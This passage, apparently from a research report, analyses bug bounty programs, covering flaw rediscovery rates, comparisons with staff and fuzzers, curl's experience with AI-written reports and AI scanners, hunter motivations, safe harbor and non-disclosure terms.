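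RAND's question is more relevant for judging bounties. Its estimate implies that an attacker with 100 secret flaws would lose about six a year to public discovery. But RAND's collection of flaws is small and secret, came from a single supplier, and has exact dates for only 61% of the flaws.

Reported duplicates also understate how often flaws are rediscovered, because few people bother to report a flaw once a fix is public. Some projects don't record duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one in its records. OpenSSL's rediscovery rate of 3.5%, based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, is therefore unreliable.

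Rediscovery depends on how much attention a flaw gets as well as how easy it is to find. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that hunters had rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% of those in the next tier. In Chromium, critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rate, which Atefi and colleagues partly attribute to their larger rewards.

The comparison between release types needs a similar adjustment. Flaws in Chromium's stable releases were rediscovered at twice the rate of those in its development releases, but they also stayed unfixed for an average of 81 days, compared with 12. Per day unfixed, the rediscovery rate was about three times as high in development releases, even though only 198 outsiders reported flaws in them, compared with 1,297 for stable releases. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find and fix the easy flaws during development and leave harder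 ones for later. This is some of the best evidence that searching makes the next flaw harder to find. The evidence is weaker for Firefox, where the daily rates are almost equal, although more outsiders reported flaws in its stable releases too.

Most rediscovery happens quickly. In *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs*, Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues fitted a curve to the daily chance that someone rediscovers a Chromium flaw whose fix isn't out yet. That chance is about 2% on the first day after the original report, 0.18% on the tenth and 0.016% on the hundredth. The daily chances add up to roughly 9% over 100 days, with more than half of that in the first ten. Apparently several people tend to find an easy flaw at about the same time, while a hard one can stay hidden for years. Google would have to release fixes within days to avoid most of this early risk, but only half reached users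 within 55 days.

### What rate makes a flaw worth buying

Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws depends on the chance of rediscovery, p. If a finder stays silent, users suffer only if an attacker finds the flaw too. If the finder reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and criminals can learn about the flaw from the fix and attack everyone who hasn't installed it. Let C_pub be the cost of those attacks, and C_priv the cost of secret attacks before a fix exists. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

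p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks and the attacks that follow a fix do equal damage, p has to be above 50% for reporting a flaw to reduce expected damage. At a rediscovery rate of 10%, secret attacks would have to do nine times as much damage as the attacks that follow a fix. At RAND's 5.8% they would have to do about 16 times as much, and at Android's 21.9% about 3.6 times. Rescorla assumed for simplicity that every rediscovery is by an attacker, which favors reporting, and still concluded that p was probably close to zero for most flaws.

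The later measurements show that p isn't close to zero, but rates of 6% to 22% could still fail this test. A better answer to Rescorla is that C_pub is close to zero for much of what bounty programs buy, so even a small p passes the test. When a bank fixes a flaw in its own website, attackers can no longer use it, and customers don't have to install anything. Software that updates itself quickly is similar. The objection still applies to devices such as home routers, which many owners never update.

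If an attack would cost D, buying the flaw is worthwhile for the vendor when p × D is greater than the cost of the finding. At the Pentagon pilot's cost of about $1,090 per valid finding, D has to exceed $18,900 if p is 5.8%, but only $5,000 if p is 21.9%. The lower the rate, the more damage a flaw must be able to do to be worth buying.

Strictly, p should be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before another honest person does. A high rate of rediscovery among hunters suggests that attackers could find the flaw easily, but also that someone else would soon have reported it. If the vendor's own staff would have found it that soon, the bounty bought only a few days or weeks of extra protection.

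### Hunters compared with staff and fuzzers

Sivagnanam and colleagues examined 21,169 Chromium reports filed between September 2008 and February 2021. Outsiders filed 9,537 of them and Google's staff filed 4,127. Another 7,505 came from automated systems, mainly ClusterFuzz, which runs Google's fuzzers on Chrome.

The groups found different kinds of flaws. Among flaws in stable releases with a recorded type, memory-boundary errors made up 43% of those staff found by hand, 30% of those found by automated systems and 22% of those reported by outsiders. Outsiders reported more problems in the user interface. A fuzzer mainly detects crashes and memory errors, so it can miss a misleading warning or a button that grants the wrong permission.

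Fuzzers caught many flaws before release, while bounty hunters mostly found flaws that had already reached the public. About half of the automated reports concerned the newest development code, and 81% of outsiders' reports concerned stable releases. Fuzzers can also find many flaws of one kind at once. After Google added a new memory checker in 2014, ClusterFuzz reported 113 flaws in a single day.

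The raw totals probably overstate the outsiders' contribution. Sivagnanam and colleagues counted 6,130 reports with the status "WontFix" as valid because ten of them had earned rewards. Chromium's team also uses that status for reports it can't reproduce or that describe intended behavior. Almost half of the outsiders' reports had no severity rating, compared with about an eighth of the automated ones, so many of the doubtful reports may have come from outsiders. The researchers also could not tell how many of the flaws Google would have found later on its own.

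Atefi and colleagues extended the data to September 2022, with 25,358 reports on Chromium and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders and insiders again differed significantly in the kinds of flaw they reported, the components affected and the severity. In the earlier study, staff working by hand had a larger share of high and critical flaws than outsiders did. In the later study, outsiders reported more of the critical flaws than insiders did. The results may be compatible, because the later comparison counts staff and automated systems together. Both studies suggest that hunters add something to internal testing, but neither estimates how much that contribution is worth.

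### The flaws that attackers used

Atefi and colleagues used a US government catalog to identify 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports, and about 71% were high-severity, compared with 45% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26% of outsiders' reports. Outsiders rarely reported flaws in XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most often. Atefi and colleagues suggest rewarding hunters for shifting their efforts toward the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit, but warn that so few cases may not be representative.

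This comparison also misses flaws that hunters report and vendors fix before attackers can use them, because the list includes only exploited flaws. Suppose attackers are equally interested in two components, and hunters find every flaw in the first in time for it to be fixed, but none in the second. All the exploited flaws would then be in the second component, and hunters would seem to be ignoring what attackers want. The list is useful for deciding where to pay more, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the bounty has already prevented.

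Sivagnanam and colleagues gave a more encouraging figure in the earlier study. They counted 170 exploited Chromium flaws, 92 of which outsiders had reported. But some of those outsiders may have noticed an attack and reported the flaw behind it, so the figure doesn't show that hunters independently found half of what attackers were using. The count of 170 also looks too high, because it came from searching the records for phrases such as "zero day", and the later study found only 37 cases over a longer period.

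### Audits and AI scanners

Auditors can list what they examined and for how long, so an audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence of security than a bounty program that receives no reports, where perhaps nobody was looking. But audits miss flaws too. Rescorla notes that several flaws from the original version of SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, were missed in audits by the team that maintained its successor, OpenSSH.

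The Pentagon's and Instructure's comparisons of bounties with audits are weak evidence. A fair test would give auditors and bounty hunters the same version of a product and equal budgets, including the cost of triage.

Such a test could also estimate how many flaws remain, using the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose auditors find 30 flaws, hunters find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The auditors found 12 of the hunters' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total, and neither group has found 42 of them. Because both groups tend to find the easy flaws, the true total is probably higher.

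AI scanners can produce many findings for the vendor to check. One scan of curl produced 45, of which five, or 11%, were confirmed. About the same share of reports were valid in the Pentagon pilot. If checking each finding costs $150, as in the earlier triage example, the checking comes to $1,350 per confirmed finding, plus the price of the scan. The result doesn't show how many flaws the scanner missed. But a vendor can repeat a scan after every change to its code, without having to attract a crowd again.

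AI scanners may also raise the rate of rediscovery. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even if both parties found it with the same tool, reasoning that attackers are likely to use widely available tools too. Their data end in 2017, and Atefi and colleagues' data end in 2022, before AI scanners were common. If such a scanner can find a flaw, an attacker is probably more likely to find it too now than in any of these studies.

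That makes those flaws more urgent to fix, but not necessarily worth a bounty, since the vendor can run the same scanner. If more vendors give their own tools a head start, as Mozilla does, bounties will increasingly pay for flaws that tools miss. Attackers are also less likely to find those flaws, so each one must allow more damage to justify its bounty.

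## Programs that paused, capped or ended rewards

The best-documented case of a bounty program overwhelmed by low-effort reports is curl, the open-source data-transfer tool. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures from before and during the surge in AI-written reports, and from the months after the project stopped paying rewards.

### curl's paid years

curl opened its program on HackerOne in April 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, about seven a month, according to the posts collected with Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The security team confirmed 73 of them (15%) as security flaws and another 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs. The other 311 (65%) were not bugs at all, apart from one report that the team was still assessing. It rated only three of the 73 flaws high and none critical.

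The bad reports did little harm in those years, because the team could usually dismiss one in a few minutes. Some hunters ran scanners against curl's website, which the program didn't cover. Others reported the site for exposing information that was already in a public code repository. But Stenberg warned in 2024 that long, convincing reports of nonexistent flaws took far more time to disprove, and that enough of them could stop the project's other work.

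At first curl paid the rewards out of donations. The Internet Bug Bounty later took over the payments, so curl contributed only its team's time. The rewards were roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, and curl received a 20% share for each.

### The flood of 2025

By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe real flaws, and the share for the whole year was lower. About 20% of submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, machine-written reports of problems that don't exist. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other hunters, in ways that were harder to spot.

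Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Dividing by the confirmed share gives the screening time per real flaw:

1.5 ÷ 0.05 = 30 hours, and 12 ÷ 0.05 = 240 hours

At the $75 an hour used in the earlier triage example, even the lower figure comes to $2,250, nearly twice curl's average reward of about $1,220.

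The share of reports confirmed as flaws had fallen by two-thirds, but the screening time per confirmed flaw probably rose by much more. If one person dismissed each non-bug in five minutes before 2025, and each remaining report took 1.5 hours, the team would have spent less than four hours per confirmed flaw. On those assumptions, the time later rose about eightfold, mostly because bad reports had become harder to dismiss. The team received eight reports in one week of July 2025, which would have taken it at least 12 hours to screen. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

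HackerOne's reputation score didn't help much, since a newcomer with a bad score could open another account. Stenberg also rejected a submission fee, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. curl stopped paying on January 31, 2026. By then the program had confirmed 87 flaws and paid over $100,000. The project also left HackerOne for GitHub's private reporting feature, partly to make the change obvious. Stenberg expected the best hunters, a handful of whom had earned most of the money, to keep reporting flaws without pay.

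### After the money stopped

Reports fell at first. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, a weekly email, mentions some early AI slop in the new inbox, but also a confirmed flaw that had been in the code for over two decades. GitHub's system suited the project badly. For example, it offered no way to publish rejected reports or label them for statistics. Stenberg called the move a mistake, and on March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

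The number of reports then rose to a record. By mid-April, one arrived every 20 hours on average, or about 36 a month, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that this was about double the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of reports were confirmed, as high a share as before the flood.

| | April 2019 to October 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
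| Rewards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports per month | 7 | about 18 | about 36 |
| Confirmed as security flaws | 15% | under 5% | 15–16% |
| Confirmed flaws per month | 1.1 | under 0.9 | about 5.6 |

The monthly figure for 2025 is half the spring rate. At 1.5 hours a report, screening time per confirmed flaw fell back to about 10 hours, but total screening time doubled from 27 to 54 hours a month. About 43% of reports during 2026 described ordinary bugs, so curl's maintainers also had much more to fix, with roughly 21 real problems reported a month in the spring, compared with 2.5 in the years up to 2024.

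For each confirmed flaw, someone has to write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, and publish an advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg described spending almost every day on this work and worried about the health of the team. By June 12 the project had 18 flaws waiting for its next release and expected to publish more than 70 in the year, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. It would publish more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous three years combined.

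curl then refused all vulnerability reports for the month of July. At the spring rate, about 36 reports could have piled up by the time it reopened on August 3. The first did arrive within 30 minutes, but the total for the week was seven, of which the team had confirmed one, as Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* and the emails after it record. That is slightly fewer than in an ordinary spring week. Most of the hunters who would have reported something in July had apparently searched elsewhere, or had not kept their findings for August. Other projects whose security teams include Stenberg saw no comparable slowdown during the summer.

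The lull at curl was short. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an early release for October 14 with fixes for 22 flaws, including the project's first high-severity one in three years. In rare conditions, that flaw would let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it in September, using the company's AI scanner, according to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and the posts below it. Since October 26, curl has asked hunters to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly.

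Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that curl had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026 by November. The paid program took more than six years to confirm that many. The 2026 count includes results from AI scans that curl had agreed to, so not all of the flaws came from bounty-style reporting. But the team now dismisses some minor issues that it would once have counted as low-severity flaws. At the old average reward, the 81 flaws would have cost about $99,000, nearly as much as the program paid out in total.

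### Why curl's figures don't isolate the effect of the reward

curl stopped paying and moved to GitHub at the same moment, so the drop in February could be due to either change. Some hunters may simply not have known where to send their reports. Projects also tend to change their rules when reports are at a peak, and reports often fall after a peak whatever anyone does.

The increase in March has the opposite problem. Hunters could use HackerOne again, as in 2025, but AI tools had improved since then. Asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Scans of curl's own code support this. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* reports that two AI scanners listed 809 potential issues, of which about 15% were real problems. In November 2026, 41 of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported were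 real problems (91%), although most were not security flaws. The older scanners may have needed less evidence to list an issue, so the improvement is probably smaller than those percentages suggest.

When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Git, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were also getting more and better reports. One of those projects was Firefox, whose maker still pays rewards. It therefore seems unlikely that the quality of curl's reports recovered mainly because the project stopped paying.

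Ending the reward may still have had a large effect that isn't visible in the figures. If better tools would otherwise have tripled reports from 18 a month to 54, then the actual figure of 36 means that ending the reward prevented a third of them. Nobody can tell from curl's data whether that happened.

It is equally hard to know how much of the 2025 flood of reports was due to money. Stenberg suspects the reward explains a lot of it. But HackerOne found that at other open-source projects that paid for flaws, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly over the same four quarters. A reward alone was evidently not enough to cause a flood, so something else about curl must have attracted hunters, perhaps its fame. Stenberg says the reason is still unknown.

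The case does show that a program can receive many real findings without paying for them. Hunters also want recognition, which can be counted as part of the reward when working out the submission threshold. If credit for a flaw in curl is worth $50 to someone and a report costs $0.50 to produce, it makes sense to send anything with at least a 1% chance of acceptance. In February 2026 a hunter appealed against curl's refusal to give a bug a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. The appeal lasted until late June, when the catalogue's operator sided with curl. No cash reward was at stake, and Stenberg declined to guess at the motive. Companies that sell AI have another reason to report flaws for free, because a finding in well-known software advertises their tools.

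This may not apply to obscure projects. Finding a flaw in a program that few people use brings little publicity, and AI companies are less likely to scan such a program without being asked.

### Google and the Internet Bug Bounty

Google's open-source program covers software that the company releases, such as the programming language Go. In March 2026 Google began requiring "higher-quality proof (like OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch)" for certain tiers of project, according to a notice quoted by CSO Online (2026). OSS-Fuzz is Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and a merged patch is a fix that the project has already accepted. The trade press described the change as a ban on AI-generated reports, but the requirement is narrower, and Google could apply it without guessing whether a person or an AI wrote a report.

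The March rule wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in the software itself. Markovic quotes Google as citing "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid". Google is still processing reports that arrived before that date and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027. It directs hunters to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements to open-source code. Google has published no breakdown by tier, so it is unclear whether the rule failed in the tiers it covered or the invalid reports came through the tiers it left out.

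Comparing Google with curl can't settle whether rewards attract bad reports, because Google and Stenberg may be describing similar reports in different words. In the autumn of 2026 Google, which paid rewards, was complaining of invalid reports, while Stenberg was writing that slop had practically disappeared from curl, which didn't pay. Google's program pays only for flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data. About 84% of curl's reports in the spring were not security flaws, so by that standard the vast majority would also have been "not valid". Stenberg considers them good because many describe real bugs. A fair comparison would need Google's figures for real but ineligible bugs.

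The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards for years, also stopped accepting new reports in 2026. SecurityWeek attributes the pause to an influx of AI-assisted research and doesn't say that the reports were false. Such a fund can run short of money even if every report is correct, because it pays for each flaw and the number of flaws found can rise much faster than donations. If other projects saw the same increase in confirmed flaws as curl, from about one a month to more than five, the fund would have needed five times as much money to pay the same rewards.

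When a shared fund pauses, hunters lose their rewards even at projects that were coping well. Node.js also lost its rewards, a few months after it had started turning away newcomers because its team couldn't keep up.

### Which programs write about their troubles

These histories come almost entirely from programs that had problems. A project that gets five reports a month and fixes them has little reason to write about it. Ruby and Rails appear in curl's story only because HackerOne had data on them, and on that evidence curl was unusual in 2025. Stenberg's Mastodon poll has the same weakness, because it lists the projects that confirmed the trend but doesn't count any that didn't.

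Case reports therefore can't show how common these problems are, what share of programs would benefit from a given rule, or how many flaws go unreported because of it. A hunter who finds the form closed in July may tell no one, leaving the project with no record of the flaw. Stenberg concluded that the July pause had gone well, but acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from it. A platform could produce much better evidence by introducing a rule at a randomly chosen half of its programs and comparing later reports between the two halves.

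### Too many false reports, or too many true ones

Wrong reports can overwhelm a program, and so can correct reports that arrive faster than its staff can fix the problems. curl was overwhelmed by wrong reports in 2025 and by correct ones from March 2026. The remedies differ, so a vendor needs to know which problem it has.

| Program | Main problem | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| curl, 2025 | False reports | Ended rewards |
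| curl, from March 2026 | More true reports than the team could handle | Closed for July; moved lesser flaws into public view |
| Google's open-source program | Invalid reports, by Google's account | Required stronger proof, then stopped product reports |
| GitHub | Low-quality AI reports | Asked newcomers for a working demonstration; made part of the program invitation-only |
| Apple | Low-quality AI reports | Capped the number of open reports per hunter |
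| Internet Bug Bounty | Unclear, but possibly too many true reports | Paused new reports |

The most promising remedy for false reports is proof that a machine can check. For example, AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) have not been a problem at curl, because about 200 automated jobs test every change and nobody needs to look at one that fails. Most security reports have no such test, but a script that triggers the flaw is a close substitute. Stenberg now asks for one with every report and says AI has made them much easier to write, so meeting the requirement takes an honest hunter less work than it used to. Apple's cap and GitHub's invitations also reduce the number of bad reports, but they shut out good ones too.

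None of this helps a team that receives too many correct reports. Suppose the staff can handle 30 reports a month and receive 36, all correct. After a year, 72 reports are waiting, and a new one waits more than two months. A stricter filter can't shrink that queue without discarding reports of real flaws. The team needs more people, fewer reports or less work per report.

The most direct solution would be more developers. Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to help fund them by paying for support contracts, but he expected few to respond. curl kept its paid support running through July, and no new customers signed up. That is a poor sign for projects hoping that a crisis will bring in money, although customers may have judged that a month without reports was harmless.

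Asking for a patch moves some of the fixing to the hunter, as does Google's redirection of hunters towards paid improvements. But this saves developers only a limited amount of work. Anthropic's scanner proposed patches for many of its findings, and a few were almost exactly right, but more often curl's developers had to work out the fix themselves. The reports were also so long that reading them was a chore.

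curl has also raised its standard for what counts as a flaw. Many recent reports combine options in ways that no real program would, and each published flaw makes security teams around the world check and update their software. Refusing the far-fetched ones saves work for everybody. But curl can't ignore every minor flaw, because a hunter can appeal to have an entry created anyway.

Handling lesser flaws in public lets outsiders help to assess them, write fixes and look for related mistakes. Stenberg concedes that it doesn't reduce the work per report. It also reveals a flaw to attackers weeks before most users can install the fix. curl accepts this risk for low- and medium-severity flaws and keeps more serious ones private. Over 90% of its reports in recent years have quickly turned out to be below high severity, so the policy covers most reports.

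Ending rewards is a better answer to too many false reports than to too many true ones, since it removes one reason to gamble on a doubtful finding. A vendor with too many true reports could instead pay only for high-severity flaws. By curl's figures, it would have paid only about $15,000 under that rule, for the three such flaws it confirmed in its bounty program's first five and a half years. But hunters would then have even more reason to exaggerate the severity of their findings, and curl's team already spends a lot of time arguing with them about it.

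### Using AI to read the reports

Most of the available figures on AI triage come from HackerOne, which sells the service and uses software agents to handle close to half of its reports. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI have provided $12.5 million for open-source projects, partly to give maintainers AI tools for processing reports, according to daily.dev's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports says Google*. Several of these companies make the models that hunters use to write AI-generated reports. The Linux Foundation, which secured the money, was itself struggling with such reports.

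The scans of curl give some idea of which parts of triage AI does well, because the scanners made their own judgments and curl's team then checked them:

| Scan of curl in 2026 | Claimed or listed | Confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |

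Nearly all the findings from the last scan identified real problems in the code, but most of those problems were not security flaws, as the scan had labeled them. The fix proposed in one finding would have created the weakness it was meant to remove. Stenberg notes that human hunters are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. An AI triager that made the same mistakes could reject nonsense, but people would still have to make most decisions about severity.

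Such a tool would have been far more useful to curl in 2025 than it would be now. In a program where 5 of every 100 reports describe real problems, a tool that judged reports correctly 95% of the time would pass on about 10, half of them real, and cut the reading by 90%. In the spring of 2026, about 58 of every 100 reports to curl described real problems. The same tool would pass on about 57 of every 100, wrongly discard three real ones, and leave the team with nearly all the fixing it had before.

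## What hunters and program staff say

Several research teams have asked hunters why they chose one program over another or why they left, which payment records and report counts don't show. Others have questioned the staff who receive the reports.

### What attracts hunters

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 56 hunters to list everything that draws them to bounty programs or puts them off. They then asked 159 hunters to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 hunters. Most of the raters probably came from 586 people the team messaged on Twitter because they had a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020.

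A statistical model turned the ratings into a "worth" for each factor, which gives the chance that a hunter would rate one factor above another:

chance of rating A above B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

Among the benefits of hunting, money had a worth of 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048. These scores imply that hunters would rank money above learning only 53% of the time and above reputation about 80% of the time.

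| Question | Rated highest | Rated lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a program | Scope, expected reward, reward table | Vendor's country |
| Benefits of hunting | Money, learning, enjoyment | Merchandise and other non-cash rewards |
| Problems | Slow or missing replies, disappointing verdicts, unclear scope | Language difficulties |
| Platform features | Easy payment, easy reporting, access to published reports | Triage by the platform |

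Hunters put scope ahead of reward because many of them use it to predict how many flaws they will find. Seven of the 24 interviewees said the reward table was a poor guide to what they would earn. One sometimes looked for programs that pay nothing, because flaws there are easier to find.

Hunters' low rating of reputation is hard to reconcile with Gal-Or and colleagues' model, in which an elasticity of 0.2 would make reputation worth four times as much as the money. Like reputation in the model, learning and enjoyment could make hunters respond less to the size of the reward, since hunters get them whatever the amount. Hunters may also underrate reputation because they want it mainly for what it brings, such as invitations to private programs.

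### Why money can matter a lot and higher rewards only a little

Hunters call money the main benefit, but the measured elasticities are only about 0.2, meaning that 10% more pay brings about 2% more flaws. These findings are compatible because a hunter's rating of money reflects whether they would hunt without pay, not how much more they would find if pay rose. Someone with a job and eight free hours a week may hunt only for the money and still have no more time to hunt when the pay improves.

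Most hunters seem to hunt part-time. About half of Akgul and colleagues' raters hunted for ten hours a week or less, and about a tenth hunted for 30 hours or more. Of the 115 whose bounty income the study reports, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year and 12 earned at least $75,000.

A small group of hunters who respond to price is enough to produce the measured elasticities. In *Fixing a Hole*, the busiest 7% of hunters made 39% of the paid reports. If their elasticity were 0.5 and nobody else responded to price, the overall elasticity would be 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.2.

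The interviews partly support this explanation. Three hunters who specialized in severe flaws cared about the largest rewards. Three others looked mainly at the payments for low- and medium-severity flaws, because they thought they were unlikely to find anything critical. A vendor that raises only its top rewards gives the second group no reason to change what they do.

Hunters' answers about their motives also depend on the question. In the survey behind Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 85% of hunters said that reporting a critical flaw was more important than making money from it. In Akgul and colleagues' ratings, money would rank above altruism about 75% of the time. It is easy to agree with a noble statement, so the ratings are probably the better evidence, though they are self-reported too.

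### Learning the work and living from it

Votipka, Stevens and colleagues interviewed 25 hunters and vendors' own testers for *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018). They found that the two groups followed similar steps but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. A specialist at a Spanish financial company told Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin and colleagues, in *People were not happy when admitting mistakes* (2026), that staff find more flaws because they can see how the systems work and outsiders can't.

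Hunters mostly learn online, on the job and from each other, so it is important to know the right people. For *Vulnerability Discovery for All*, Fulton, Katcher and colleagues interviewed 16 people from marginalized groups in the first half of 2021, recruiting them through social media, bounty companies and organizations that support such groups. All 16 had experienced some kind of bias. Six had trouble getting colleagues or other experts to share information, and five said a lack of entry-level jobs made mentors hard to find. Three hid their identities behind online names, which is easier in bug hunting than in an office.

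Five of the 16 participants in Fulton and colleagues' study said that uncertainty over whether a vendor would acknowledge a flaw had put them off. One had joined a program whose vendor offered a payment and then withdrew it, calling the finding merely informational. Fulton and colleagues argue that unpaid work is harder on people who already earn less. But only seven participants reported ever taking part in a bounty program, so the study is better evidence about security work in general than about bounty programs. Akgul and colleagues' survey can't supply the missing evidence, because only two of its raters and none of its interviewees were women.

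Ellis and Stevens call bug hunting piecework. They drew on more than 40 interviews for *Bounty Everything*, according to SIWPS, a Columbia University institute that hosted a launch event for it. They argue that vendors use hunters' labor while denying them the job security and access that regular security staff have, and that a badly designed program can sustain a business that keeps releasing flawed software. In Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs*, Ellis says hunters tend to live in less wealthy countries, where a dollar buys more.

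Fourteen of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees valued being able to choose their hours, and nine complained of not knowing whether or when they would be paid. Five said the uncertainty kept them from hunting full time, including one who thought they could earn "over 150 grand" but couldn't rely on money that arrived so unevenly. The arrangement suits people who want extra income much better than people who need it for rent. Whether it exploits the second group depends on what other work they could get, which these studies didn't measure.

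### Complaints that higher rewards don't fix

Slow or missing replies were the worst problem in Akgul and colleagues' ratings, and 30 of the 56 hunters in the first survey had listed them unprompted. Hunters disagreed about whether the wait for a first answer, a severity rating, a payment or a fix matters most. Four said they could accept late payment as long as the vendor kept them informed. Keeping hunters informed would cost much less than hiring more staff.

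Disappointing verdicts came next. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees had disagreed with a vendor's assessment, and five suspected that vendors sometimes cheat. Two hunters said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about scope, and another said that exploiting flaws becomes more tempting after a frustrating dispute.

Ten interviewees had struggled with vague, outdated or otherwise unclear scopes. Narrow scopes can also be hard to stay within, because a permitted page may send requests to systems that the vendor has excluded. Rewriting the rules takes a vendor little work, but if it widens the scope, it gets more reports and needs more people to read them.

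Program staff describe the same disputes much more calmly. Rivera Pérez and colleagues interviewed 18 people at 15 organizations, most of them Dutch, between February 2025 and January 2026. Seven mentioned disagreements over whether a flaw was real or how severe it was, and one called them "normal". A flaw with the maximum severity score may be harmless in a particular product because of protections an outsider can't see. Hunters are probably less calm partly because a lower rating may cost them most of the reward, while staff may face only one difficult call.

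Slow replies often result from problems inside the organization. Alomar, Wijesekera and colleagues (2020), in *You've Got Your Nice List of Bugs, Now What?*, interviewed 53 security practitioners and found problems with trust, communication, funding and staffing. At large companies in the newer study, staff could spend a long time finding out which team owned the affected product. Developers were often skeptical of a stranger who told them their software was broken.

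The two main studies of program staff differ on how serious a burden handling reports is. Walshe and Simpson (2022) surveyed 39 security professionals and interviewed eight, who complained of poor reports, inflated severity and high volume. Rivera Pérez and colleagues found the same problems in milder forms. One participant said that an initial rush of reports had settled to one or two a week.

That reassurance applies mainly to programs that don't pay. Of the 12 organizations with a disclosure program, only one usually paid for reports. It received about 2,000 a year, about 100 of them valid. None of the others that gave a yearly or weekly figure received more than roughly 100. The interviews also ended before the surge of reports in spring 2026.

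### Safe harbor

Testing someone else's website can break laws against unauthorized access, even if the tester means well. A safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules.

Only four of the 56 hunters in Akgul and colleagues' first survey listed safe harbor as a benefit. But when the researchers asked hunters to rate it, it ranked fourth of ten benefits and fifth of 15 reasons for choosing a program. The same hunters rated legal threats among their smallest problems, probably because they avoid vendors who might sue. Six of the 24 interviewees wouldn't consider a program without a safe harbor, and four avoided only vendors that had sued before. Eight could recall legal action against a hunter.

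A promise of safe harbor can meet resistance inside a company. Rivera Pérez and colleagues spoke to a policy specialist whose legal and regulatory colleagues feared that a disclosure program would encourage people to hack the company's products. However, a safe harbor protects only people who follow the program's rules, so a vendor can still act against someone who copies customer records or demands money.

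A vendor can give up its own right to sue, but it can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test touches. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the country's main anti-hacking law. This policy reduces the risk of prosecution, but a later administration could change it, and it doesn't stop private lawsuits. Akgul and colleagues therefore support proposals for a general safe harbor in law.

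### Payment on condition of silence

Researchers and software companies once argued over whether to publish security flaws. Supporters of publication said companies wouldn't fix anything without public pressure, while companies said it helped attackers. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) describes the compromise, called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder keeps the flaw private while the vendor works on a fix, then publishes it. Many finders allow 90 days.

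Bounty programs can make that temporary silence permanent. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* put private programs under "strict non-disclosure by default" and tell hunters who intend to publish not to join them. Most of the platform's programs were private when Sridhar and Ng studied it. Albert, in *Everything Old Is New Again*, argues that such terms break the bargain behind coordinated disclosure because they can stop finders from ever sharing what they found. Albert wants platforms and companies to ban agreements that require non-disclosure, and notes that not all of them are enforceable under contract law.

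Jonathan Leitschuh found a serious flaw in the Mac version of Zoom, the video-calling program. According to an article quoted on dotat.at, Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd that came with a non-disclosure agreement. He refused the money, gave Zoom 90 days and published when it had not shipped a patch. Zoom fixed the flaw after the bad press. A hunter who accepts such terms can no longer press the vendor for a fix by publishing. In The Stack's *When irresponsible disclosure becomes the only responsible option*, a hunter describes a report that the vendor confirmed and rewarded. The vendor refused to list the flaw in the public catalogue, so customers had no way to learn that they were exposed.

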